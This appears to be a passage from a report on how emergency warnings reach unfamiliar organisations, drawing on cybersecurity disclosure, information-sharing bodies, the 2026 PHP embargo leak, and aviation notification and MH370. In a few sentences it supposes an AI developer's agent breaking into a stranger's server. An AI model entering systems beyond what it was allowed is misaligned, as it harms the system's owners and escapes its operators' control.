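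The newest result is discouraging. In March 2026, Vallet and Monnier (*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, 2026) found serious weaknesses at many French shipping firms and ports. They emailed private reports to some of these organisations, mostly to named contacts, and checked again in November. The organisations that received a report had fixed 52% of the serious problems, and the others had fixed 54%.

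The recipients were not chosen at random, and the comparison covers only 79 problems. The data are compatible with a true benefit of 20 points or harm of about the same size. The eight-month wait could also hide faster repairs. If the warned firms made their repairs in April and the rest in September, both groups would look the same in November, although the warning had saved five months.

A message can also reach its recipient without leading to action. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in 11 countries. Most handled such warnings routinely and removed harmful content like phishing pages. But they regarded flaws in a customer's website as the customer's responsibility, and low fees gave them little reason to do more. The warnings had reached people who could act but thought it was someone else's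 job, one of the failures that Mileti and Sorensen described in public warnings.

### From routine warnings to emergencies

These experiments concern routine, often automated warnings about flaws that an attacker might never use, so ignoring one can be reasonable. Stock and colleagues wrote to 360 WordPress site owners who had opened a report but not acted. Of the 15 who replied, six saw no need for a repair. An organisation that hears of an actual break-in has much more reason to act, so the low repair rates probably understate the response to a real emergency.

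The closest case to an emergency in this research is Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software that became international news in 2014. Operators who were warned patched about 50% more often than those who were not, even though the flaw had been public for weeks. The publicity may have made the warnings more effective, because recipients could confirm the danger in the news. When a developer reports a break-in by its own AI agent, the recipient usually has no news coverage to check the report against.

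In other ways the experiments overstate how well contacting strangers would work in an emergency. They count a repair that took three weeks as a success, but an intruder can do a lot of damage in three hours. Recipients were also asked for simple fixes such as updating WordPress, which is much easier than taking a booking system offline to look for altered records.

The findings about contact details probably carry over best to emergencies, because an email to an address that doesn't exist will bounce however urgent it is. A sender with one serious warning can telephone, write to several people and keep trying until someone answers, which researchers with 35,832 warnings couldn't do. But this takes time, and reaching the wrong department adds to the delay.

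### Exercises with partners

Van Hove and colleagues recommend that outsiders test reporting procedures regularly. An unannounced test message is about the smallest exercise two organisations can hold, and it would have exposed the missing form and the unreachable address in one morning. It would not show what people do after reading it. A tabletop exercise, in which organisations talk through their response to an invented emergency, covers those decisions but usually does not test whether the message would have arrived. A full simulation can test both under time pressure.

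Before the Manchester Arena bombing, researchers ran a simulated terrorist attack for 13 teams of commanders from different emergency services. Each team had to decide whether to send non-specialist responders into a dangerous area to help the injured. One of the researchers later wrote in The Conversation that only four teams sent them in, and that many teams deliberated for a long time when they needed to decide quickly. In the response to the Manchester bombing, too few responders likewise entered the room where the bomb exploded.

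The commanders believed they shared the goal of saving lives. To the police this meant stopping the attacker, to the paramedics treating casualties, and to the fire service having safe procedures in place before taking a serious risk. They could not do all three at once. The researchers argue that the services' joint decision model may have reinforced these divisions, because it let everyone assume they already agreed. Strangers in similar jobs had a comparable problem at the American wildfires, perhaps because they assumed too much about each other.

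Only thirteen teams took part, so if the exercise were repeated with many more, the share sending responders in could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 58%. The simulation also didn't compare teams that had practised together with teams that hadn't. It is evidence that an exercise can reveal a weakness before a disaster does, but it can't show whether practice fixes the weakness.

The real cases don't settle whether exercises help. Several local leaders in Oklahoma City had taken part in an exercise together before the bombing, but they already knew each other, so the exercise may have added little. Manchester's police had held exercises but had not acted on the lessons. Sir John Saunders nevertheless recommended regular "high fidelity" training that exposes responders to the stress of an attack. Such training may well help people act under pressure, but the police duty officer would still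 have been overloaded unless someone had also given some of his tasks to other people.

Researchers could use the method of the notification experiments to test exercises directly. They would recruit willing organisations, choose half at random to hold the exercise this year, and have the rest wait until next year. Some months later, they would send every organisation a warning from an unfamiliar sender and measure how long it took to reach someone with authority to act. They would not announce the warning in advance, because organisations expecting a test would check their inboxes for it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share responding within a day, they would need about 100 organisations in each group. That is more than twice as many as in each group of the Dutch comparison of policies, but far fewer than in the email campaigns.

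## Standing channels in cybersecurity

People who defend computer networks began building standing channels in 1988, after an emergency in which they lost the use of their own network. They now have coordinators, membership exchanges, published contacts and rules about what recipients may pass on.

### The Morris worm and the first coordinator

On 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the internet. It often copied itself onto the same machine so many times that the machine stopped working. The internet then connected just over 60,000 computers, and the worm caused thousands of them to shut down, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

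Programmers at several universities soon worked out how to stop the worm, but they normally reached each other by email, which ran over the failing network. Many administrators had unplugged their machines for protection, which cut them off from anyone with a fix. A friend of Morris tried to post instructions anonymously within hours, but the message took more than a day to get through. Make Tech Easier reports that a few institutions carried tapes between buildings. Almost a month later, several software makers still had not supplied patches for two of the holes the worm had used.

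An informal network of users and administrators brought the worm under control, according to National Academies Press' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams*. But the internet was outgrowing this arrangement. William Scherlis, who helped with the response from the Pentagon's research agency, told *Communications of the ACM* that the worm was "a tipping point, when scale overtook trust". He and a colleague proposed a team staffed around the clock. Castro's *Recommendations from the 8 November 1988 Post Mortem of the Virus Propagation* records that a meeting of experts unanimously backed a central office where site managers could report problems and get solutions. The Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), opened on 14 November, 12 days after Morris released the worm.

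Other agencies and countries soon set up their own teams, which had trouble coordinating when another worm spread in October 1989. In 1990 the teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). FIRST admits teams that existing members vouch for and keeps a directory of their contact details, but does not handle incidents itself. A team in Norway can use the directory to find a vetted contact in Brazil without having dealt with anyone there.

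This adds a second level to the coordinator model. If 100 national teams each serve 1,000 organisations, linking all 100,000 organisations directly would take about five billion links. Going through the teams takes 100,000 links between organisations and their own team, plus 4,950 between teams. However, a warning then has to pass through two intermediaries, and in the notification experiments warnings often failed to get past one.

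### Reporting a flaw to its maker

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, CERT/CC became a go-between for people who find flaws and companies that can fix them. A coordinator helps when the finder can't get an answer, or when dozens of companies use the same faulty code and all need a fix ready on the day the flaw becomes public. It finds a contact at each company, passes on the details and negotiates the publication date. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, even if the company has no fix, so a company can't keep a flaw secret for long by ignoring the report.

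Finders who want to contact an organisation directly can look for a *security.txt* file. Under a standard published in 2022, organisations put this text file at a fixed address on their websites. It must contain a contact and an expiry date, which the standard recommends setting less than a year ahead. A forgotten file becomes visibly out of date, unlike the dead forms and unreachable mailboxes that van Hove and colleagues found at Dutch municipalities. However, someone can renew the date without checking that anybody reads the mailbox.

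The standard also warns that an intruder who controls a website can change its security.txt file and receive the reports. Anyone reporting a break-in on that server therefore has good reason to confirm the address elsewhere, for example with the national response team. The risk matters little for a researcher reporting a flaw that nobody is exploiting.

Many of the people who receive such reports are volunteers who maintain free software in their spare time. The PHP Foundation supports the development of PHP, the programming language behind most of the web. Its *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises maintainers to reply quickly, even if they have nothing substantial to say yet, and to promise only what they can deliver. When one of the foundation's security engineers began scanning PHP projects for flaws, nearly every maintainer was supportive. The foundation's *One Month of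 Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) mentions one negative exchange and one person whom the engineer had not yet managed to reach. This response was far better than the email campaigns received, but many of these maintainers had approached the engineer first, and all of them knew the foundation.

### Marking what recipients may pass on

People share more readily if they know where the information will go next. The Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains, gives them a set of labels for this:

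| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who received the message or were in the meeting |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need it |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

Organisations with no prior contact can use the labels of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) instead of negotiating a confidentiality agreement during an incident. The protocol dates from 1999 and is not legally binding, as the internet company Akamai notes in *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*. It works only if everyone follows it and the label stays attached to the information.

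A separate agreement, called an embargo, sets the date on which a flaw may be made public, and that date can also be lost when a report is passed on. GitHub, where many projects handle security reports, has a private reporting form with no field for an embargo date. The PHP Foundation pointed this out in August 2026, two months before PHP suffered the best-documented embargo failure in recent years.

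### The PHP leak of October 2026

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used an AI model to find two serious flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. About 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). The PHP project gave patches in confidence to distributors (the companies and projects that package PHP for users) and planned to publish them at 14:00 UTC on 22 October.

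The PHP Foundation later published an account of what went wrong. The times below come from the summary in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), except the first, which came from Amazon and is reported in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws against a decoy server run by Amazon |
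| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project warns users and brings the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack, and copies spread after it deletes the original |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, one of the companies with early access, releases software containing the fixes |
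| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fixes |

One of the first people to post the numbers was a self-employed consultant with no connection to the organisations involved. He wanted to alert other administrators, and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* (2026) quotes his apology. If his account is right, nobody in that chain meant to break a confidence, but someone passed on the warning without the embargo.

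Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the company's decision to release the fix early, saying he had consulted several other researchers and made it available to everyone, not only to customers. The PHP Foundation replied that attackers could compare the fixed software with the old version and work out the flaw while most users still had no patch. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* makes the same objection to filtering rules that block an attack before its disclosure date, because attackers can test which requests the rules block. Fastly sells protection for websites, so it has a commercial interest in criticising competitors who moved first, but its technical point is sound.

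Each additional recipient makes an embargo harder to keep. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *q* of letting the secret out, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 1%, the chance is about 18% for 20 recipients and 63% for 100. But if an organisation is left out, its users have to wait for an update after the flaw becomes public. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Linux distributions and companies that support old versions of PHP received the patches in advance.

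It is hard to show that the leak did much damage. The reference numbers came out about 23 hours before the fix, after the flaws had stayed out of public view for roughly two months. Three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the flaws were difficult to exploit on real systems. More serious attacks followed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026), Check Point traced campaigns against its own security devices back to 30 October, and the attackers installed backdoors and destructive tools.

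Those campaigns began nine days after the fix came out, when any attacker could study it. In mid-November, more than half of some 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, according to figures in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). Slow patching therefore probably left far more servers open to attack than the lost day of secrecy did. The attempt on 17 October is more troubling, because it came before the public leak. Someone may have passed on the details privately, or someone else may have found the flaws independently. Embargoes don't protect against independent discovery, which AI models are making easier.

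Security agencies in Australia and Europe took the unusual step of warning administrators before a patch existed. iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate also posted its alert on social media. This proved useful because the directorate later took its own website, including the guidance on it, offline as a precaution. As in 1988, defenders had published their advice on a system that the emergency made unsafe to use.

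### Membership exchanges

Most of the people in the PHP disclosure had a technical role in fixing the same software. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) serves one sector, such as banking or healthcare, whose firms face similar attackers. The US government encouraged industries to form these centres in 1998, and financial firms opened theirs the next year.

An ISAC usually charges a membership fee, which pays for analysts and a watch desk. If a hospital receives an email with a malicious attachment, its staff can send the centre the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the file. The analysts check the report, remove the hospital's name if it wants to stay anonymous, add a Traffic Light label and send the details to other members, who can search their own systems for the same file. Members also meet and hold exercises. An organisation with no contacts in the sector may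 at least be able to reach a member through the watch desk.

The US government tried to speed up this exchange by automating most of it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a system called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which passes *indicators* between computers. These are technical signs of an attack, such as an internet address that attackers have used.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, who audits CISA, found that more participants do not necessarily mean better warnings. Participation grew and the volume of indicators rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, but the information was not always good enough to identify or stop a threat, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024). A hospital given only an internet address doesn't know what the attacker did, or whether blocking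 the address would also cut off a supplier.

The number of AIS participants then fell by 56%, from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to a later audit reported by The Record. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period, which CISA partly blamed on one federal partner that had stopped contributing, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The average number of indicators per participant therefore fell by about 84%, so the system had evidently depended on a few large contributors. In September 2025, the inspector general reported in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* that CISA had met the law's requirements but still had no final plan for continuing to use AIS.

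### Members who take more than they give

These figures support the common objection that most members of an exchange wait for others to contribute. Suppose a bank spends $2,000 of staff time writing up an attack, and the report saves each of 50 other members $300. The other members save $15,000 in total, but the bank is $2,000 worse off. It might sensibly keep quiet, and if every member reasons this way, nobody shares anything.

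Members who only read the shared information don't use it up. A small clinic may have nothing worth contributing for years and still need the warnings, and its fee helps pay the analysts. Silent members cause trouble mainly when contributors resent them enough to leave, or when there are so many members that nobody trusts the group with sensitive reports. The number of indicators a clinic shares is also a poor guide to whether it would report a serious attack or whether the watch desk could reach it at night, and both matter more in an emergency.

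An exchange can also give contributors something back. CISA sends researchers anonymised feedback on what happened after they passed on a tip, according to SANS, a security training organisation. This takes little effort and lets researchers see that their work was worth doing. An exchange that depends on a few contributors could sensibly put more effort into keeping them than into making everyone else contribute equally.

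### The Conficker Working Group

Much of the best cooperation in computer security happens in smaller *trust groups*, whose members admit people they know or can vouch for. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, severely tested one of these groups.

Every day, each computer infected with the Conficker worm generated a list of 250 domain names and checked them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of the names to send instructions. Researchers worked out how the worm produced the list, so they could register or block the names first. Microsoft, security companies, academics and registries, the organisations that run internet domains, formed the Conficker Working Group to do this together. In early 2009 the author released a version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 top-level domains, such as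 those for individual countries. The group then had only weeks to get help from registries around the world, including many it had never dealt with. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, helped the group reach them.

The group's *Lessons Learned* report (2011), funded by the Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with participants. They largely agreed that the group's greatest success was keeping the malware's author from using the domain names to control the infected machines, and that its greatest failure was not getting those machines cleaned up; millions were still infected.

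The two tasks are useful to compare because the same people attempted both. Blocking the names required about a hundred registries to cooperate, and each could act on a list as soon as it trusted the source. Millions of computer owners had to act before the infected machines could be cleaned up, and most of them had never heard of the group. The group could organise the registries through personal trust and one well-placed coordinator, but it could not reach all the owners that way.

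The group's success is also less certain than participants' agreement suggests. Later versions of Conficker could receive updates directly from other infected machines, and the author updated them this way in April 2009, so blocking domain names never cut off control completely. The author may also have held back because of the publicity. Still, the group's work is good evidence that a trusted core can recruit strangers quickly when it can tell them exactly what to do and a body they already deal with supports the request.

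### Legal protection for sharing

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the legal and commercial risks for companies that share indicators and defensive measures with each other or with the government. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections:

- Companies that share are exempt from some liability, including under antitrust law.
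- The government does not have to release what they share under freedom of information laws.
- They keep legal privilege and trade secret protection for it.
- Federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes.

These protections lower *W*, the sender's cost in the earlier calculation. They cover only the act of sharing, so a company whose own mistake caused a break-in can still face a claim over it.

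The law expired at the end of September 2025 during a government shutdown. Congress restored it on 12 November, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026, and renewed it retroactively on 3 February, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). In September a stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law to 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long renewal over free speech concerns.

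The first lapse lasted six weeks, long enough to give some idea of how much the protections matter. Computer Weekly reports that it seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, and Errol Weiss, the security chief of the healthcare ISAC, told Paubox that it had almost no effect among his members. This is weaker evidence against the law than it seems, because Weiss's members already had contracts and habits of sharing, and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the law. A company deciding whether to share with a stranger for the first time has more reason to wait for its lawyers, and nobody counts the warnings that such companies decide not to send.

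Industry groups make much stronger claims for the law. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), they also warn that Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for finding and patching flaws with AI, depends on the law's protections. These groups represent companies that benefit from the liability exemptions, but their complaint about short extensions is reasonable, because a company can't design a long-term channel around protections that may end in a few weeks.

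### A duty to report that is not yet in force

Sharing under the 2015 Act is voluntary. In 2022, after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). CIRCIA will require hospitals, utilities and many other organisations to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA would use the reports to help the victim, look for patterns and warn other potential targets, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026).

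None of these duties applies until CISA issues a final rule. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own later target of September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

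According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), CISA estimated that its 2024 draft rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. Critics in Congress and industry say the draft is too broad and overlaps with dozens of existing rules. A broad rule could also overwhelm the people who read the reports. If one covered organisation in 20 had a reportable incident in a year, CISA would receive about 43 reports a day, and someone would have to identify the few that called for urgently warning others.

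The 72 hours begin when the organisation reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. This gives its staff time to establish some facts, but CISA may not hear of the attack until three days later, and must then find and warn the next target. The rule is therefore better suited to revealing a long campaign than to stopping an attack that spreads within hours.

### Warnings from an agency to a stranger

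CISA already warns organisations that have never dealt with it, and its pre-ransomware notices are the largest documented example. Criminals who break into a network often spend hours or days exploring it before they steal or encrypt anything. *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic* (Romans) describes how CISA tries to use that time to warn victims. A researcher or security company sees signs of an intrusion and tells CISA, which identifies the victim and has its staff get in touch. If the victim is abroad, CISA goes through that country's national response team.

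The programme grew quickly. CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023) reports that the agency had notified more than 60 organisations by March 2023. It sent more than 1,200 notices in the full year. According to Cybersecurity Dive, these included more than 150 to US healthcare organisations, and 294 of the alerts also went to partners in 27 countries. A forum post, *Saw this in the Risky Biz newsletter today*, repeats figures from CISA's review of 2024, when it sent 2,131 notices and the total reached 3,368. That leaves 1,237 notices from before 2024, which is consistent with the 2023 figure and implies a rise of about 72%.

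Finding the right contact at an organisation sometimes requires legal power. According to TechYes' *Cisa ransomware warning program*, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in 2024 that the agency occasionally used its subpoena power to identify the right person at an organisation that had not signed up for its services. CISA used this power in a related programme of warnings about vulnerable devices. Few other organisations that send warnings can compel anyone to disclose contact details.

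Even then, some recipients think the call is a scam, according to SANS. It doesn't say how many, so the resulting delay is unknown. A well-known sender is easier to believe but also more attractive to impersonate. CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)*, the page for the programme on vulnerable devices, explains how to verify that a call or email comes from the agency, so recipients can check the caller by a separate route, as the wary German website owners did.

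The totals show that CISA can send warnings to thousands of organisations, but not how many of them acted in time. A randomised test would be hard to justify because it would leave some victims unwarned during a break-in. CISA could still record when it received each tip, when it reached someone with authority, and whether the attacker had already struck by then. Comparing victims reached within six hours with those reached after two days would give a rough idea of the benefit of early warning, although organisations that answer the telephone quickly may also have better security.

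A standing channel also needs staff to make the calls. CISA lost more than a third of its workforce in 2025, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). By November 2026 it had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more. New staff can take over a telephone line once they have clearance and training, but the researchers who send CISA tips will need longer to get to know them.

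## Duties to notify and confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation shares safety information in several ways, and people who want AI companies to copy it often don't say which one they mean. A treaty annex requires governments to tell each other about accidents. Agreements between neighbouring air traffic control centres set out how quickly a controller must raise the alarm about a missing aircraft. Confidential reporting schemes collect accounts of mistakes and near misses so that others can learn from them. Of these, only the control-centre agreements are for emergencies still in progress.

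### Telling other governments about an accident

An airliner can crash in one country, belong to an airline from a second and come from a factory in a third. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires the country where the accident happened to notify the countries of registration, of the operator, of design and of manufacture. For jets and any aircraft over 2,250 kg, that country must also notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation (ICAO, *Annex 13*, current edition, 2024).

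Annex 13 calls for notification with "a minimum of delay" by the quickest suitable means, such as telephone or email, but sets no deadline in hours. The notice should cover 13 items, including the aircraft's identity, the time and place, the number of dead and injured, any dangerous goods, and a way to reach the investigators at any hour. If details are missing, the sender must send the notice without them and supply them later.

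The sender can also find an address easily. ICAO publishes a list of investigation authorities, and their addresses on aviation's own message network consist of a four-letter location code followed by the letters YLYX. The recipients have agreed to set up these addresses, unlike the security@ addresses that researchers tried when warning website owners.

The country where a serious incident happened may not know about it. A crew might narrowly avoid a collision, for instance, and mention it only after flying home. Under Annex 13, the country of registration or of the operator then has to notify the country where the incident happened. An earlier edition of the annex, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), notes that a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result. This duty to notify is the part of Annex 13 closest to the position of an AI developer whose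 agent has entered a stranger's server, because it falls on the side that knows what happened.

A notified country gains the right to take part in the investigation. It must pass on relevant information about the aircraft and crew, and it may appoint an *accredited representative*, an investigator who joins the other country's inquiry, along with advisers. A manufacturer cannot take part in its own right, but its engineers can join as advisers to their government's representative. Countries that help can also join. According to ATSB's *MH370 operational search reports*, Australia took charge of the search in the southern Indian Ocean on 17 March 2014 and appointed a representative two weeks later.

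The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and under Annex 13 it should not assign blame. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, gives a deadline of 30 days for a preliminary report on accidents that attract a lot of public attention, and 12 months, if possible, for the final report. The notice therefore starts an inquiry, and any rescue depends on the control centres.

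### The night of MH370

When an aircraft crosses a boundary between control centres, each centre may assume that the other is talking to the aircraft. Neighbouring centres therefore sign agreements that set time limits. Under the agreement between Malaysia and Vietnam, the receiving centre must call the sending centre if it has not made two-way contact within five minutes of the aircraft's expected time at the handover point, even if there is no evidence of an accident.

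Malaysia's rules set out three phases. Controllers declare *uncertainty* when they doubt an aircraft's safety, *alert* no more than 30 minutes later if they still can't find it, and *distress* an hour after the uncertainty phase began. In a distress message, controllers tell other centres and rescuers that the people on board are probably in grave danger.

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. At 01:19 the Kuala Lumpur controller told the crew to contact Ho Chi Minh City, and they said good night. The aircraft passed the handover point at 01:20, and its symbol disappeared from the radar display 42 seconds later. Ho Chi Minh had expected it at 01:22. The *Safety Investigation Report* (2018) by the Malaysian ICAO Annex 13 Safety Investigation Team for MH370 makes it possible to compare the required times with the actual ones:

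| Action | Due | Taken | Late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho Chi Minh tells Kuala Lumpur that it has no contact | 01:27 | 01:39 | 12 min |
| Kuala Lumpur alerts its rescue centre | 01:39 | 05:30 | 3 h 51 min |
| Kuala Lumpur issues the distress message | 02:27 | 06:32 | 4 h 5 min |

The investigators put the deadline for the distress message one hour after the first call was due. If the hour is counted from when Ho Chi Minh actually called, the deadline becomes 02:39, which hardly changes the result.

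The missed five-minute deadline explains little of the delay. If Ho Chi Minh had called on time and everything else had taken as long as it did, the distress message would have gone out at 06:20. The line between the centres also worked, and their controllers spoke 17 times about MH370 that night. At 01:57 the Kuala Lumpur controller complained that the first call should have come within five minutes.

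One reason for the delay was that each centre thought the other was responsible. Ho Chi Minh took no emergency action because the aircraft had never contacted it. Kuala Lumpur's supervisor wrote in the log that his centre's job was to help Ho Chi Minh find the aircraft. The investigators concluded that Kuala Lumpur had to raise the alarm, because the last radio contact took place in airspace it controlled. But the rule they quote also mentions the centre whose airspace the aircraft is about to enter, if the last contact was close to the boundary. MH370 was less than nine nautical miles from the handover point at the time, so two controllers could easily read the rule differently.

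The airline's operations centre then gave false reassurance, saying that the aircraft was over Cambodia and later giving coordinates off Vietnam. Its staff were reading a tracking program that projected positions from the flight plan. They lacked enough training to use it, and the one on duty had not noticed that the position was a projection. Kuala Lumpur's supervisor accepted that the aircraft was still flying and returned to the rest area at about 02:30.

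At 03:30 the airline admitted that the positions were unreliable, but nobody alerted the rescue centre for another two hours. The false positions therefore explain only about the first hour after the distress message was due. Staffing probably contributed to the rest of the delay. Half the controllers were on a scheduled break, and people without the required training were covering the planning position. At about 05:20 an airline captain suggested that the aircraft had never left Malaysian airspace, and the controller said he would wake the supervisor. The rescue centre opened ten minutes later.

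The rescue coordinator then took another hour to send the distress message because he lacked details. The message gave the wrong departure time, left out the section on search and rescue, and misspelt the code word for distress. Under Annex 13, countries must not delay an accident notice because details are missing, and the same principle would have helped here.

Two organisations that could have helped heard nothing from the controllers for hours. Singapore was responsible for search and rescue where the aircraft disappeared, but it learned of the problem from Hong Kong and called Kuala Lumpur at 05:09. Malaysia's military had followed the aircraft on radar as it turned back across the peninsula, and took no action because it seemed friendly. Under Kuala Lumpur's manual, controllers were to inform military radar units about a lost aircraft, but, as on 11 September, the civilian side did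 not tell the military in time. The military last saw the aircraft at 02:22. If Kuala Lumpur had asked the military at 01:39, it would have had 43 minutes to learn where MH370 was going.

Nobody can say whether this would have saved anyone, because the investigators could not determine why the aircraft changed course. It would at least have told searchers early on that the aircraft had turned west. The organisations involved had a direct line, daily contact and written deadlines. Of the seven steps of a warning, finding the recipient and getting through took almost no time, and most of the delay came before someone with authority acted.

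The Malaysian investigation team recommended refresher training, a review of the duty roster and a quick-reference card for emergencies at every controller's desk. It told Vietnam to follow the agreement and to observe ICAO's language standards, because its controllers apparently hadn't understood, and so hadn't answered, a question from Kuala Lumpur about emergency procedures. ICAO adopted rules that require airlines to track large aircraft over oceans at least every 15 minutes, and new large aircraft to transmit their position automatically when in distress. The automatic signal is probably the more dependable remedy, since it doesn't require a tired controller to decide that something is wrong.

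### Reporting mistakes without punishment

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but it had no way to share the information with other airlines.

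The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. It lets pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else report a mistake or hazard in confidence. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, explains that the FAA expected people to be reluctant to report to it directly because it enforces the rules.

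Reporters also get limited protection from punishment, under terms in an FAA circular that NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* cites. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA may still find a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. In the earlier calculation, these terms lower *W*, what a reporter stands to lose by speaking up, but only for events where waiving the penalty does the public little harm.

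The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has collected over 2.3 million, according to NASA. These figures show that people are willing to use the system, but they don't measure how dangerous flying is. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the reports as a statistically valid sample. Reports of near collisions could double, for example, because pilots had twice as many or because they became twice as likely to report them.

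It is also hard to measure how many accidents the system has prevented, because it was introduced nationwide all at once and airliners gained better instruments and ground-proximity warnings over the same decades. The best evidence is the individual hazards that reports brought to light, which make it plausible that the system is useful but don't show how much.

A second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), fills part of this gap. The FAA began it in 2007, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, combines the data from dozens of airlines. The data include flight recordings as well as staff reports, so analysts can count unstable landings whether or not pilots report them. Airlines take part on the understanding that the FAA will not use the data to punish them. Each airline can compare its own record with the combined data without seeing the record of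 any named competitor.

A large safety database can contain a warning for years without anyone acting on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. US investigators found that existing data showed thousands of close approaches between helicopters and airliners around the same airport. This is one failure, and it does not show how often people fixed hazards in time.

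Neither programme can serve as an emergency line. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, told InvestigateWest that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days. If a pilot took the full ten days to file, 13 days could pass between the incident and someone reading the report. That would be too long for a port authority with an intruder in its booking server. It would have been fast enough for TWA 514, because the United crew's near miss came about 42 days before the crash, which would have left four weeks to warn other airlines.

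Hiring more staff would not solve this. NASA keeps reporters' identities confidential, which encourages honesty, but the recipient of an urgent warning needs to know who sent it and how to reach them. NASA can alert the FAA to a continuing hazard, but it does not control aircraft or send rescuers.

### Whether AI should copy aviation

The SAFE proposal for AI incident reporting cites aviation as a model. The case for copying aviation rests on its safety record and on its habit of sharing bad news between competitors. The usual objection is that aviation, unlike AI, has few operators, licensed staff, known equipment and accidents that are hard to miss. How much each advantage matters depends on which of aviation's arrangements AI would copy.

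Annex 13 needs only a short list of recipients because each country has an authority to receive notices, whereas an AI agent could enter the systems of almost any organisation. Supporters of the Annex 13 approach can reply that few companies build the most capable AI systems, and that these companies could notify governments, which would then find the affected organisation. This is a good answer to how a warning would reach a government. But a government coordinator would then have to pass it on, which the Dutch response teams often failed to do. The reply is also weaker for AI models with downloadable weights, since anyone with enough computing power can run them.

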